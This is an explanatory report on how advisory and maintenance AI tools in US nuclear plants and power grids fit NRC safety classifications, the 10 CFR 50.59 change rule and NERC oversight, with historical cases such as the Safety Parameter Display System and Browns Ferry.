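# Advisory AI and non-safety classification in nuclear plants and power grids

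## Who decides in plants and control rooms, and where AI tools now sit

Advisory AI in the power industry is software that gives information, predictions or recommendations to the people who run nuclear plants and electric grids, but leaves the action to them. Its use spread quickly in the United States in 2025 and 2026. Federal rules for both settings cover in detail who may operate equipment and what the equipment must do in an emergency, but they cover the software people consult when making decisions in much less detail. Whether that is a gap or a sensible division of effort depends partly on who holds authority, which differs considerably between nuclear plants and grids.

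### The nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, oversees civilian reactors. It issues licences, conducts inspections, and makes and enforces regulations (NRC, 2026). The company that runs a plant holds the plant's licence. The licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and required tests. The company cannot change these specifications on its own.

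Operators need licences too. A reactor operator may work the controls of a particular plant, and a senior reactor operator may also direct others who do. Both must pass a written examination and an operating test, much of it on a simulator, and NRC regulations forbid the company to let anyone without such a licence work the controls. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately needed to protect the public and no permitted action would be adequate, but a licensed senior operator, at a minimum, must approve the departure.

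Most of the scrutiny comes before the plant runs. The company submits its design and an analysis of how the plant would behave in accidents, and NRC staff examine both. Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act also requires hearings in reactor licensing, though the Commission has revised how it conducts them several times. In 2007, according to the Federal Register (2026), it removed the provisions that specified which safety and environmental findings the presiding officer had to make. Once the plant is running, 10 CFR 50.59 (the "change rule" in this report) lets the company make many changes without asking the NRC first.

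The operators are a small part of the workforce. Engineers decide whether a vibrating pump can wait until the next shutdown, planners decide which repair comes first, and analysts read the inspection data from pipes and welds. Most of the new AI tools are for these engineers, planners and analysts, who don't need an operator's licence for this work.

### The grid control room

No agency licenses the electric grid as a whole. In 2005, after the blackout of August 2003, Congress passed a law that made reliability standards for the high-voltage network mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes the standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission, approves them or sends them back. Companies that own and run the network must follow the approved standards and can be fined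 for violations.

System operators in those companies' control rooms direct power flows and keep supply and demand in balance from minute to minute. They may also cut load, which means deliberately disconnecting customers to keep a local problem from spreading. NERC certifies them by examination, and they keep their certification through continuing training.

Nobody reviews a grid company's forecasting or control-room software the way the NRC reviews a reactor design. NERC's standards set out what a company must be able to do and what records it must keep, and auditors from NERC's regional bodies check the evidence afterwards. These standards apply mostly to the high-voltage network. The local wires to homes and shops, where a good share of the grid industry's AI experiments take place, come mainly under state regulators.

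### What the tools do

Nearly all of the 94 US reactors received offers to bring AI into their operations in 2026, and most accepted. *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineering society IEEE, reported this in an October 2026 article that Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length. Much of the AI on offer deals with paperwork, which the article describes as a reactor's main output besides electricity.

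Document search has had most of the publicity. In November 2024 the startup Atomic Canyon announced that it had installed its Neutron Enterprise software at Diablo Canyon, the last working nuclear plant in California. Pacific Gas and Electric, which runs the plant, bought eight NVIDIA H100 processors for the project, according to The Markup (2025). The software uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant records and a language model then writes an answer from them. Communications of the ACM reported that the utility aimed to cut searches through decades of NRC reports and rules from hours to seconds.

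The same company now supplies the industry's shared tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). It won the work in a competitive solicitation, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). It developed NIVA with three organizations that the plants belong to: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry polices its own operating standards; the research institute EPRI; and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. After a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced on 18 August that every member plant could use NIVA.

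NIVA has two working parts. A Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI's technical reports. An Operating Experience Assistant finds accounts of past events at other plants by matching meaning rather than keywords. The retrieval engine learned the industry's vocabulary from more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Answers cite the source records so users can check them. A third part, for troubleshooting, is still in development, with a pilot due later in 2026. It will guide users through technical questions, such as what to do next about a failing valve, rather than find documents.

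Sorting defect reports is an older use. Plant staff write a report whenever they notice something wrong, from a cracked sidewalk to a reactor fault, according to the *IEEE Spectrum* article. Someone must then judge how serious each report is and who should handle it. Exelon, which then ran the country's largest nuclear fleet, presented its work on automating this process twice in 2021, according to the agendas of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. Nuclearn, a company founded that year by two nuclear veterans, gave a talk at the second of those meetings on nuclear uses of large language models, a year before ChatGPT. Its products now include one for defect reports.

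Other tools analyze sensor data. According to the consultancy Verdantix, Constellation and Blue Wave AI Labs used AI at the Limerick station in Pennsylvania to flag sensors that had drifted out of calibration before they triggered costly power reductions, and Constellation is extending the pilot to its other plants. In July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines live sensor data with work history, operator logs and procedures to diagnose alarms. Nuclearn says it is already in use at several plants. Engineers also use AI to review component inspection data during maintenance shutdowns, and the tools flag and rank items while qualified staff make the final decision, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026).

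At the NRC's September 2025 workshop, Nuclearn's chief executive, Brad Fox, gave a talk on how AI was changing the paperwork under the change rule, which plants use to work out whether they need the NRC's permission for a change. An AI tool can thus help write the document used to decide whether the regulator looks at a change.

Support for the operators themselves is less advanced. Argonne National Laboratory has built a diagnostic system called PRO-AID, which compares live plant data with a simulation of the plant in normal condition. When the two differ, it calculates the probability of each possible fault, and a language model explains the result and answers operators' questions. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the engineers added a symbolic engine to confine the language model to the data and the models. They tested the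 system at a laboratory facility for sodium-cooled reactor components, so it is still unproven in a commercial control room. Nuclearn (2026) and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced in August that Nuclearn plans to build "AI-assisted operator decision support" using simulator data, but neither firm gave a date.

On the grid, the established use of AI is forecasting. A Utility Dive survey from early 2025 described Amperon's forecasts of weather, demand and prices, with short-term models that now run and retrain every hour. Demand forecasts affect how much generation system operators keep ready for the evening. Hitachi Energy, a vendor, claimed that its tool forecast prices 20% more accurately than people did, but gave no method for the figure. The survey also covered software inside smart meters that reads the local network 32,000 times a second. In a demonstration, it reacted to voltage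 swings caused by electric-car charging, which is closer to control than anything the nuclear vendors sell. Utilidata, the firm that makes the software, complained that utilities could not act on most of the software's suggestions because they lacked the communications equipment.

### How close the tools are to the controls

The *IEEE Spectrum* article stresses that the language models from Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". This fits what the companies describe if it means that the models have no access to controls. Equipment AI reads from the plant historian, a database of sensor readings, and gives an engineer a diagnosis, but it does not move valves. The claim that the models are far from operations is much harder to accept, since a product that tells staff in real time what an alarm means is fairly close to operations in any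 ordinary sense of the word.

In an opinion piece, Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, the analyst Steve Saunders counts four US reactors with AI in live operation. Two belong to Constellation, which he says uses AI for predictive maintenance, fuel-cycle planning and monitoring temperatures inside the core. He cites no document for the core monitoring, which could mean a trend chart for fuel engineers or a display that operators watch. The other two belong to Purdue University and Pacific Gas and Electric. The latter's publicly reported tool at Diablo Canyon searches documents, so "live operation" in his count apparently includes document search as well as core monitoring.

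Idaho National Laboratory and NVIDIA are working towards a demonstration of an autonomous reactor run by AI, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. Regulators would examine such a system before it ran a commercial plant. It is less clear how they would treat a tool that only advises operators and controls no equipment.

The NRC has no rules written specifically for AI. Its staff reviewed the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and in October 2024 the NRC published the finding that this framework was generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. (The agency's pages now often use "super intelligence", or SI, for the same technologies, following an executive order of 29 September 2026.) Matt Dennis of the NRC was more cautious in February 2025. He said the regulations are flexible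 enough, but that it "gets a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify that an AI system is explainable enough to meet them, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

### The argument for treating advice as control

Someone who thinks the present arrangement misses something important could put the case in five premises.

1. The class of function that software performs triggers regulatory scrutiny; its influence on people does not.
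2. Advisory and maintenance AI usually falls outside the trigger.
3. The output of these tools still shapes decisions on which safety depends.
4. Human approval does not reliably catch the tools' errors.
5. Where approval adds little, the tool is in effect in control.

The policy conclusion is that regulators should treat heavy reliance on a tool as control by the tool, regardless of who formally has authority, but all of the premises are disputed.

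The first premise is roughly right about nuclear equipment. The NRC's strictest requirements apply to a legal class called "safety-related", which covers what a plant relies on to shut the reactor down and contain a release in the accidents its design must withstand. But the NRC also inspects how a plant trains its people and handles defects, and an inspector who finds a bad decision can ask what led to it. The premise fits the grid less well, because the grid has no advance review that a function's classification could trigger.

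The word "usually" matters in the second point. A program that searches old reports is easy to classify, but one whose output a plant uses to show that it has met a required test is not. People in the industry also reject the idea that these tools have no oversight. The *Public Utilities Fortnightly* article holds that plants can qualify and govern them within existing processes.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the tool. *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) reports that a language model helped solve a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. Auxiliary feedwater removes heat from the reactor when the normal supply fails, so a wrong diagnosis could matter a great deal. However, the report comes from the vendor and describes a success. A defender could fairly reply that engineers have always looked things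 up, and that a faster search tool does not make the decision.

The fourth is a factual question about people, and vendors respond to it with design features. NIVA's citations let a user check what an answer contains, but they help little with omissions, because a relevant event that the search missed has no citation. The American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) includes the view of a consultant, Yavuz Arik, that people are needed to make sure the data and calculations are accurate, and that AI helps when the data are known to be accurate. On that view, the benefit depends on human checking, whose reliability is in question. It is also unclear how far findings about people in other jobs apply to licensed operators, who train for equipment failures throughout their careers.

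The fifth premise is partly a question about words. Operators depend heavily on their thermometers, but nobody would say that the thermometers run the plant. An adviser that selects evidence and proposes an action is less like a thermometer, but where the line falls between advising and running the plant is open to argument. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, draws it at machines making decisions that could affect what a plant does, and he expects people to stay involved in running plants for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese account of the *IEEE Spectrum* article. The five premises assume that a person will be there and concern how much difference that person makes.

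Someone could accept all five and still reject the conclusion. Regulators could instead require a plant to measure how often its staff catch a tool's mistakes, or to record when they overrule it. Strict treatment can also make a plant less safe if it keeps out a good diagnostic tool. Fox, who sells such tools, names alarm fatigue and the retirement of experienced engineers as two of the industry's biggest risks. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but a plant that rejects his product still faces both.

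## What "safety-related" and "non-safety" mean at a nuclear plant

The NRC's safety-related class rests on one short definition. According to eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, part of the government's online text of the rules, safety-related structures, systems and components are those that a plant relies on to keep working during and after "design basis events", the accidents and disturbances its design must withstand. Each must help to assure at least one of three functions:

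- the integrity of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, meaning the vessel, pipes, pumps and valves that hold the high-pressure water around the fuel;
- the ability to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down;
- the ability to prevent accidents that could expose people off the site to doses comparable to the limits in the rules, or to reduce their consequences.

All other equipment is non-safety, whatever its practical effect on risk.

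The definition covers structures, systems and components, which can include a pump, a cable or the computer that trips the reactor. It does not cover an engineer's belief about a pump or the source of that belief. Suppose an engineer accepts a language model's prediction that a vibrating safety-related pump will last until the next shutdown. The model is not safety-related, although its prediction may affect whether the pump works when the plant needs it. Researchers who study automation grade tools by how much of a decision they take over, but section 50.2 has no such scale. It also defines a reactor's "controls" as apparatus and mechanisms whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level. A program that recommends control actions to an operator is not part of the controls under this definition.

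The rules do cover some advice. Section 50.2 also defines a "basic component", which it uses for reporting defects at plants under construction, and Part 21 has a similar definition for operating plants. The term includes safety-related analysis, testing and consulting services associated with the hardware, whoever performs them. A supplier who sells a faulty stress calculation for a safety-related pipe therefore has something to report, even if the supplier never touched the pipe. The vendor of a diagnostic model could be in the same position if a plant bought the model's output as a safety-related analysis. A plant can avoid this by buying the model as ordinary software and having its own engineer take responsibility for the analysis.

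The NRC's online glossary entry *Safety related* adds procedures and controls to the regulation's list. Under this broader definition, an emergency procedure could be safety-related even if the AI tool that helped draft it was not.

### What the class requires

Appendix B to Part 50 contains eighteen criteria for quality assurance, including design, purchasing, testing, corrective action and record-keeping. They apply to work on safety-related equipment as well as to the equipment itself. An engineer who plans a repair to a safety-related pump therefore works under Appendix B and must keep records of the work.

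Safety-related electrical equipment is labeled Class 1E. The plant must qualify this equipment by showing, through tests or analysis, that it would work in the heat, steam, radiation or shaking of the accident in which the plant needs it. For instruments and control systems, NRC guidance also covers protection against radio interference and power surges. It includes the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even when any one part has failed.

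The regulations call these extra requirements "special treatment". The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) defines them as requirements that give more assurance than normal industrial practice that equipment will perform its function. Non-safety software is usually held only to normal industrial practice. Special treatment is expensive and slow, and a language model that can give different answers to the same question would have difficulty passing the tests. Vendors therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep their products out of the safety-related class, and plants have a similar reason to buy them as non-safety.

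### Between the two classes

The NRC's system has always included a broader category, "important to safety". The general design criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 use this term for equipment that gives reasonable assurance that a plant can run without undue risk to the public. Safety-related equipment is the core of this group. Under Section 50.49, on the qualification of electrical equipment, the group can also include non-safety equipment whose failure could stop a safety function, and certain instruments that monitor the plant after an accident. The rule covers those instruments because operators need the information, so the NRC has sometimes extended its requirements to equipment whose only job is to inform people.

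eCFR's *§ 50.69 Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* separates a component's legal class from its importance. Under this rule, a plant may choose to sort its equipment into four Risk-Informed Safety Classes (RISC).

| Category | Legal class | Effect on risk and safety margins | What the plant must or may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | Significant | Keep special treatment and check that it supports the performance assumed in the analysis |
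| RISC-2 | Non-safety | Significant | Check the treatment, monitor performance and report failures |
| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low | Drop Appendix B and much other special treatment, but keep "reasonable confidence" that the item works |
| RISC-4 | Non-safety | Low | Drop the same requirements wherever they apply |

A plant needs a licence amendment to use this system, and must show the NRC how it will sort its equipment. The sorting starts from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines estimated failure rates for equipment and people to calculate how often an accident would damage the core. Outside reviewers check the model. A panel with expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering then categorizes whole systems, so the plant cannot pick out single components for lighter treatment. The plant must also show that any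 increase in core damage frequency from relaxing the treatment of RISC-3 items would be small.

The regulation contains no numerical cut-off for "significant". The usual ones come from NEI 00-04, a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute that the NRC accepts with some clarifications. It uses two measures of importance:

- **Fussell-Vesely importance** is the share of core damage frequency that comes from accident sequences in which the item fails. A value above 0.005, or half a percent, marks the item as a candidate for the significant group.
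- **Risk achievement worth** is the core damage frequency with the item assumed to have failed, divided by the normal frequency. The cut-off is 2 for a single item and 20 for a common-cause failure, in which several similar items fail together for the same reason.

At a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, for example, a pump passes the first cut-off if its failures contribute more than 1 in 20 million per year to that total. It passes the second if losing it altogether would raise the total above 2 in 100,000 per year. An unreliable pump can score highly on the first measure because its failures already contribute to the risk. A very reliable valve may contribute almost nothing and still score highly on the second, because losing it would greatly increase the risk.

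An advisory tool is hard to score this way because only items in the risk model receive a score. Risk assessments include the chance of operator error, and an analyst could in principle estimate how a diagnostic program changes it. Section 50.69 also requires the plant to consider functions that its risk assessment leaves out, so the panel could discuss such a tool. But the process begins with a list of the plant's systems, which is unlikely to include a search program on an engineer's laptop.

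In most older plants, the electric pumps that provide emergency cooling are safety-related. In a passive design such as the AP1000, gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas provide emergency cooling for the first 72 hours without outside power or operator action. These plants also have electric pumps, which operators would normally use first, but the pumps are non-safety. Two AP1000s, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026).

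In the mid-1990s, NRC staff worked out a policy for these plants called regulatory treatment of non-safety systems. It covers any non-safety system the plant needs for purposes such as coping with a total loss of AC power, continuing safety functions beyond 72 hours, or keeping core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. The system stays non-safety, but the plant accepts controls on its reliability and availability. This is a precedent for regulating something in proportion to how much a plant depends on it, although the policy applies to pumps and generators, not to advice.

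### The classes in Part 53

Part 53, a new set of rules for licensing reactors of any type, took effect on 29 April 2026. Existing plants keep their licences under the older rules, so Part 53 matters mainly for new reactors. According to eCFR's *§ 53.460 Safety categorization and special treatments*, an applicant must use at least three classes. eCFR's *§ 53.020 Definitions* sets them out as follows:

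- **Safety-related** equipment is what the applicant relies on to show that the plant meets the safety criteria in section 53.210, which concern design-basis accidents. It must meet the applicable parts of Appendix B.
- **Non-safety-related but safety-significant** equipment provides adequate defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) or performs functions that matter to risk. It warrants special treatment, which may include selected parts of Appendix B.
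- **Non-safety-significant** equipment does neither and warrants no special treatment.

Part 53 makes the middle class a standard category. Operating plants could have such a class only by volunteering for section 50.69 or, in a passive design, through a special policy. Part 53 has no equivalent of RISC-3, the class for safety-related items of little importance, because it classifies equipment as safety-related only if the equipment warrants special treatment.

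The new text also gives more weight to people. In section 53.020, an "event sequence" includes the successes and failures of operators as well as equipment. Under section 53.460, the choice of special treatment must account for the human actions needed to prevent or limit an accident. An applicant might therefore have to put a diagnostic program in the middle class if its safety analysis credited the program with helping operators act in time. If the analysis assumed that operators would manage without the program, the applicant could still install it and argue that it belonged in the lowest class, however much operators came to use it.

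The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, called Appendix T, with quality requirements graded by an item's contribution to safety and risk. It would also add a definition of "design basis event" to section 50.2, with draft guidance on numerical thresholds for sorting events. Equipment is classed as safety-related based on those events. If the NRC moved a rare accident out of the design basis, equipment that a plant needed only for that accident could leave that class without any physical change. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Seeks to Incorporate Latest IEEE Safety Standards for Nukes* (2025).

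### The Safety Parameter Display System

The closest precedent for today's advisory software is a computer display that the NRC ordered plants to install after the accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in March 1979. The emergency pumps worked, but operators cut back the cooling water because a misleading level reading led them to believe that the reactor system held too much water. The control room displays made this mistake easier to make. *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues, 1989), a later review by NRC staff, found that the unit's displays were widely scattered and mostly described single components. Operators fixed on a few readings and paid attention to irrelevant faults.

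The remedy was the Safety Parameter Display System, a screen that showed the most important readings together so that operators could quickly judge the plant's condition. The NRC's *Supplement 1 to NUREG-0737* (1982) set out the basic requirements for the display and had each plant agree its own schedule with the agency. By the time of the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for the Waterford plant in Louisiana, every operating licence holder had to have one.

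The NRC required the display but did not require it to be safety-grade, so it did not have to meet Class 1E qualification or the single-failure criterion. The NRC reasoned that operators already had qualified instruments and the screen only added to them. Plants did have to isolate the display electrically from the safety systems so that a fault in it could not spread to them. The NRC also let plants install their displays without prior approval, because it expected a quick improvement in safety and did not want its reviews to delay it.

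Many of the displays worked poorly. Staff visited six operating reactors in 1985 and found three of the six displays highly unreliable, in some cases two years after the plant had declared them operational. Lapinsky and colleagues then reported that only 12 of 57 units had displays that the staff considered adequately reliable. Nine showed incorrect information that could mislead operators, and 11 were unacceptably slow to show changes in the plant. At several plants, managers told operators not to use the display at all. Where staff found false information, they told the plant to switch the display off.

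Some of the errors came from averaging. A pressurized-water reactor might have three sensors for coolant pressure, and some displays showed the mean of all three without checking whether one had failed. If two sensors read 1,800 pounds per square inch and the third is stuck at 3,000, the average is 2,200, which is close to normal operating pressure, so operators could miss a serious drop. Better systems rejected readings outside a sensor's possible range, compared the others, threw out any that disagreed too much and averaged the rest. Another display, meant to warn of thermal shock to the reactor vessel, averaged the cold-water temperatures of all four coolant loops, although the plant's limits applied to the coldest loop. Some systems also let people as far away as a corporate office replace real readings with typed-in values, with no visible mark.

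The staff attributed these failures to weak verification and validation (the checks that software meets its specification and does what its users need), poor maintenance, and plants declaring a display operational before finishing its design or training the operators. They did not blame the non-safety class, and the 12 reliable units showed that a non-safety display could be good. But the class did not require those checks in advance, and the NRC found the faults only because it had made the display compulsory and then examined the displays. Plants that buy diagnostic assistants today do so by choice, so inspectors have no similar order to enforce.

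The comparison has limits. The counts cover defective displays and do not measure how often one led to a bad decision. Many of the 1980s operators also quickly learned to distrust a system that froze or raised false alarms. A language model that is fluent and usually right would give operators fewer signs that it was unreliable.

### Browns Ferry, 2006

Non-safety equipment can also cause trouble without advising anyone. On 19 August 2006, Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama, lost both of the recirculation pumps that drive water through its core. Power was still high for the remaining flow, so the reactor could have become unstable. The operators performed a manual scram, an immediate shutdown, as plant procedures required.

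The pumps had stopped because the controllers that set their speed had stopped responding. The NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007) traced this to excessive traffic on the plant's internal computer network. Each device on such a network has to spend time reading messages sent to all devices, including those meant for others, and too many messages can make it slow down or lock up. A controller for the water-purification system, on the same network, failed at the same moment. Tests at the site confirmed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to disable the pump controllers. The company could not establish whether the purification controller had caused the excess traffic or had failed because of it.

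None of the failed devices was safety-related, but the NRC concluded in its notice that the event had "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems". The company disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting and later installed firewalls. The NRC asked other plants to consider whether they had similar problems, but the notice did not require them to do anything.

The NRC (2007) gave a more reassuring account in a letter to members of Congress who had asked about the event. Its chairman, Dale Klein, wrote that the operators had shut the reactor down from 40 percent power and that all safety-related systems had performed as designed. The NRC had not conclusively found the source of the excess traffic, but it had ruled out a cyber attack because the control network had no connection outside the plant. Klein also cited a design rule in section 50.55a(h) that requires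 that credible failures in other systems not prevent safety systems from doing their job.

Both accounts are fair, because a failure in non-safety equipment forced a shutdown and brought the safety systems closer to being needed, but the barrier between the two classes held. That barrier, like the isolators on the 1980s displays, protects against faults that travel through wires and networks. Neither protects against an operator or engineer who believes a wrong reading and acts, with full authority, on safety-related equipment, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

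### Equipment that must work, and advice about it

The strongest argument for the classes is that inspectors, test laboratories and engineers have limited time. A plant has far more equipment than they could examine to the highest standard, and some of it must work regardless of what engineers think about it, such as the emergency pumps that have to start if a pipe breaks. Classifying equipment by function also gives fairly consistent results. Two engineers can usually agree whether a valve forms part of the coolant boundary, but they might argue for months about how much a search tool influences their colleagues. Extending special treatment to everything that informs a decision would include spreadsheets, textbooks and telephone calls, and would leave less time for equipment such as the pumps.

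An industry standard, ANS's *Safety and Pressure Integrity Classification Criteria for Light Water Reactors* (2011), covers functions, systems, components and parts, down to consumables. A plant can therefore assign a class to the lubricant for a safety-related pump, but it has no corresponding entry for a recommendation about when to change that lubricant.

Other NRC rules and guidance cover some of what the equipment list leaves out. One section of the NRC's Standard Review Plan covers systems that give operators the information to assess the plant and decide how to respond to abnormal events, including alarms and the Safety Parameter Display System. An AI display in a new reactor's control room could well fall under that section. Appendix B applies to the engineer's work on a safety-related pump, whatever tools the engineer uses. At an operating plant, the change rule may also require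 the company to evaluate a new tool before installing it.

These provisions work best for a control room screen or a calculation signed by an engineer, and worst for the document search tools and diagnostic assistants that plants are now buying for engineers and planners. If an engineer postpones work on a pump because such a tool missed the report of an earlier failure, the plant's records will show that the pump was properly classified and the evaluation was signed, but probably not that the tool missed the report.

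## When a plant change needs regulatory approval

Under the change rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the company that runs a nuclear plant decides whether a change needs the NRC's permission. The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence amendment for significant changes, and the NRC has wide discretion to define "significant". Getting an amendment is slow. The company sends the NRC an analysis, the staff review it, and members of the public may ask for a hearing. Under hearing rules that the NRC published in November 2026, amendments generally go on a track meant for reviews of about 12 months, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). If the change needs no amendment, the company can go ahead as soon as its own engineers have signed the paperwork.

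### The three steps

The review of a plant change starts with the plant's final safety analysis report, which contains the design description and accident analysis from its licensing. The company must keep this report up to date. The change rule applies to the plant and its procedures as the report describes them, so equipment that the report leaves out falls under the rule only if it can affect something the report includes. NEI 96-07, a Nuclear Energy Institute guideline that the NRC endorsed in 2000, divides the review into applicability, screening and evaluation.

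At the applicability step, an engineer checks whether the change rule applies. A change to the technical specifications always needs an amendment. Other regulations govern changes to the quality assurance program, the security plan and the emergency plan. NEI 96-07 also excludes purely administrative procedures and maintenance that returns equipment to its original condition.

At the screening step, the engineer considers whether the change would adversely affect a "design function" described in the safety analysis report, or how the plant performs or controls that function. Changes to the report's calculation methods, and tests the report does not cover, can also require evaluation. The size of an adverse effect does not matter yet, so if a replacement valve closes a second later than the report assumes, the change goes on to evaluation.

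At the evaluation step, the company must obtain an amendment if the change would do any of eight things:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already evaluates;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident, usually the radiation dose;
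4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a fission product barrier, meaning the fuel cladding, the coolant boundary or the containment;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the design or analyze accidents.

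Engineers mostly judge "minimal" without calculating it. When the NRC last rewrote the rule, many commenters wanted it to say explicitly that it did not expect quantitative analyses, according to an NRC staff paper (1999). NEI 96-07 does give thresholds for engineers who have numbers. For example, an increase is more than minimal if it more than doubles the likelihood that a component malfunctions.

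If a change passes all eight criteria, the company keeps the written evaluation and sends the NRC a short summary at least every 24 months. If a change is screened out, the company doesn't have to send a summary, but it keeps records of the screening, which an inspector can ask to see.

In 2020 the NRC endorsed Appendix D to NEI 96-07, which applies the three steps to digital equipment. Much of it concerns software faults that could disable several pieces of equipment at once. A company can judge such a fault unlikely enough to set aside based on the design, the quality of the development work and the software's operating history. Appendix D also covers operators' screens and controls. The engineer considers whether the new equipment makes it harder to monitor the plant, assess the situation, plan a response or carry it out, for example by slowing the operators down or making conditions more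 difficult to judge. If it does, the engineer must then consider whether this harms a design function. The guidance therefore covers information and advice, at least in the control room.

### A document assistant

The review of an assistant that searches documents, such as NIVA, would probably end at the first step. The assistant is not part of the plant described in the safety analysis report, and it controls nothing, so a company would treat it as office software. If an engineer uses it to rewrite an operating procedure, the change rule still applies to the new procedure. The engineer who screens the procedure looks at its instructions to operators, whether or not AI helped write them.

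If a planner postpones a repair because the assistant missed a past failure, neither the plant nor its procedures have changed, so there is nothing to screen.

### An adviser that diagnoses alarms

Whether a tool that diagnoses alarms needs regulatory approval depends on who uses it. Software that reads stored sensor data and sends a diagnosis to an engineer's desk would probably screen out, as long as it could not send anything back to plant equipment.

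If the same software were on a control room screen, the four tasks from Appendix D would apply, and two competent engineers could reach different answers. One could argue that the adviser can only help, because the alarms, qualified instruments and alarm procedures all remain in place. The NRC reasoned similarly about the Safety Parameter Display System in the 1980s. The other could argue that when the adviser is wrong, a confident but false diagnosis makes the plant's condition harder to judge, which is one of the harms engineers are supposed to look for under Appendix D. Both would be applying the guidance correctly, but under the first reading a company could install the tool without going on to evaluation.

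A plant would find it harder to screen out the adviser if it rewrote its emergency procedures to tell operators to consult the adviser, because those procedures determine how operators perform design functions. NEI 96-07 already has tests for a new operator action that the safety analysis relies on. The action must appear in procedures and training, operators must be able to complete it in time, and the evaluation must consider whether they could recover from credible errors. A company could adapt these tests to an adviser, although they were not written for one.

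The company screens the adviser once, before installing it. Operators might use it at first as a second opinion and a year later consult it before they look at anything else. Because nobody has modified the plant, the change rule does not prompt another screening. Vendors also retrain their models. A company could reasonably treat a new version as a change or as routine upkeep of the same tool, depending on its own software procedures.

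### A predictor of fuel limits

In a boiling-water reactor, a fuel rod can overheat if a film of steam forms around it and insulates it from the water. The technical specifications set limits to prevent this, and at higher power the plant must check its margin to them at least once a day, using core monitoring software that works from neutron detectors inside the core. Fuel engineers also have to predict these margins months ahead, when they choose the fuel and plan the control rod positions. The plant may have to reduce power if the predictions are too optimistic, and the company buys more fuel than it needs if they are too cautious. Machine learning suits this problem because every past operating cycle provides a record of predictions and measurements.

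Blue Wave AI Labs, which has worked with Constellation, presented tools for core management at an NRC workshop in September 2024. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes them only as optimizing core management and improving the accuracy of documents. Whether a plant would need approval to use them depends on whether they could replace an approved calculation, which the summary leaves open. A predictor that only helps engineers plan would probably stay outside the change rule, because the approved software would still check the result every day. A predictor that set the limits would need a license amendment, since the technical specifications list the approved methods for calculating them. One that took over the daily check would probably also need an amendment, under either criterion 8 or the technical specifications.

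In an intermediate case, an engineer who trusts the predictor may choose a fuel loading that leaves a thinner margin than before. None of the eight criteria applies, because the limit has not changed and the approved calculation still governs, but the tool has influenced how close to the limit the reactor runs. This seems tolerable because the predictor, unlike the alarm adviser, is backed by a daily check that will reveal a bad prediction, and the likely result is a loss of power output.

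### The risk results proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed two changes to the rule, in the same package that would redefine "design basis event". One would let plants use risk calculations to satisfy criteria 1 and 2. The 1999 version did not allow this, although the Commission recognized that it might become possible later.

A plant could show that an increase was no more than minimal by calculating the change in core damage frequency and in large early release frequency, which is the estimated yearly probability of an accident that releases a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave. The plant's risk model would have to "fully encompass" the change, and the NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth. Plants could still use engineering judgement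 instead. The other six criteria would not change, so a plant could not use the new route to justify higher radiation doses, although POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the route as covering consequences too.

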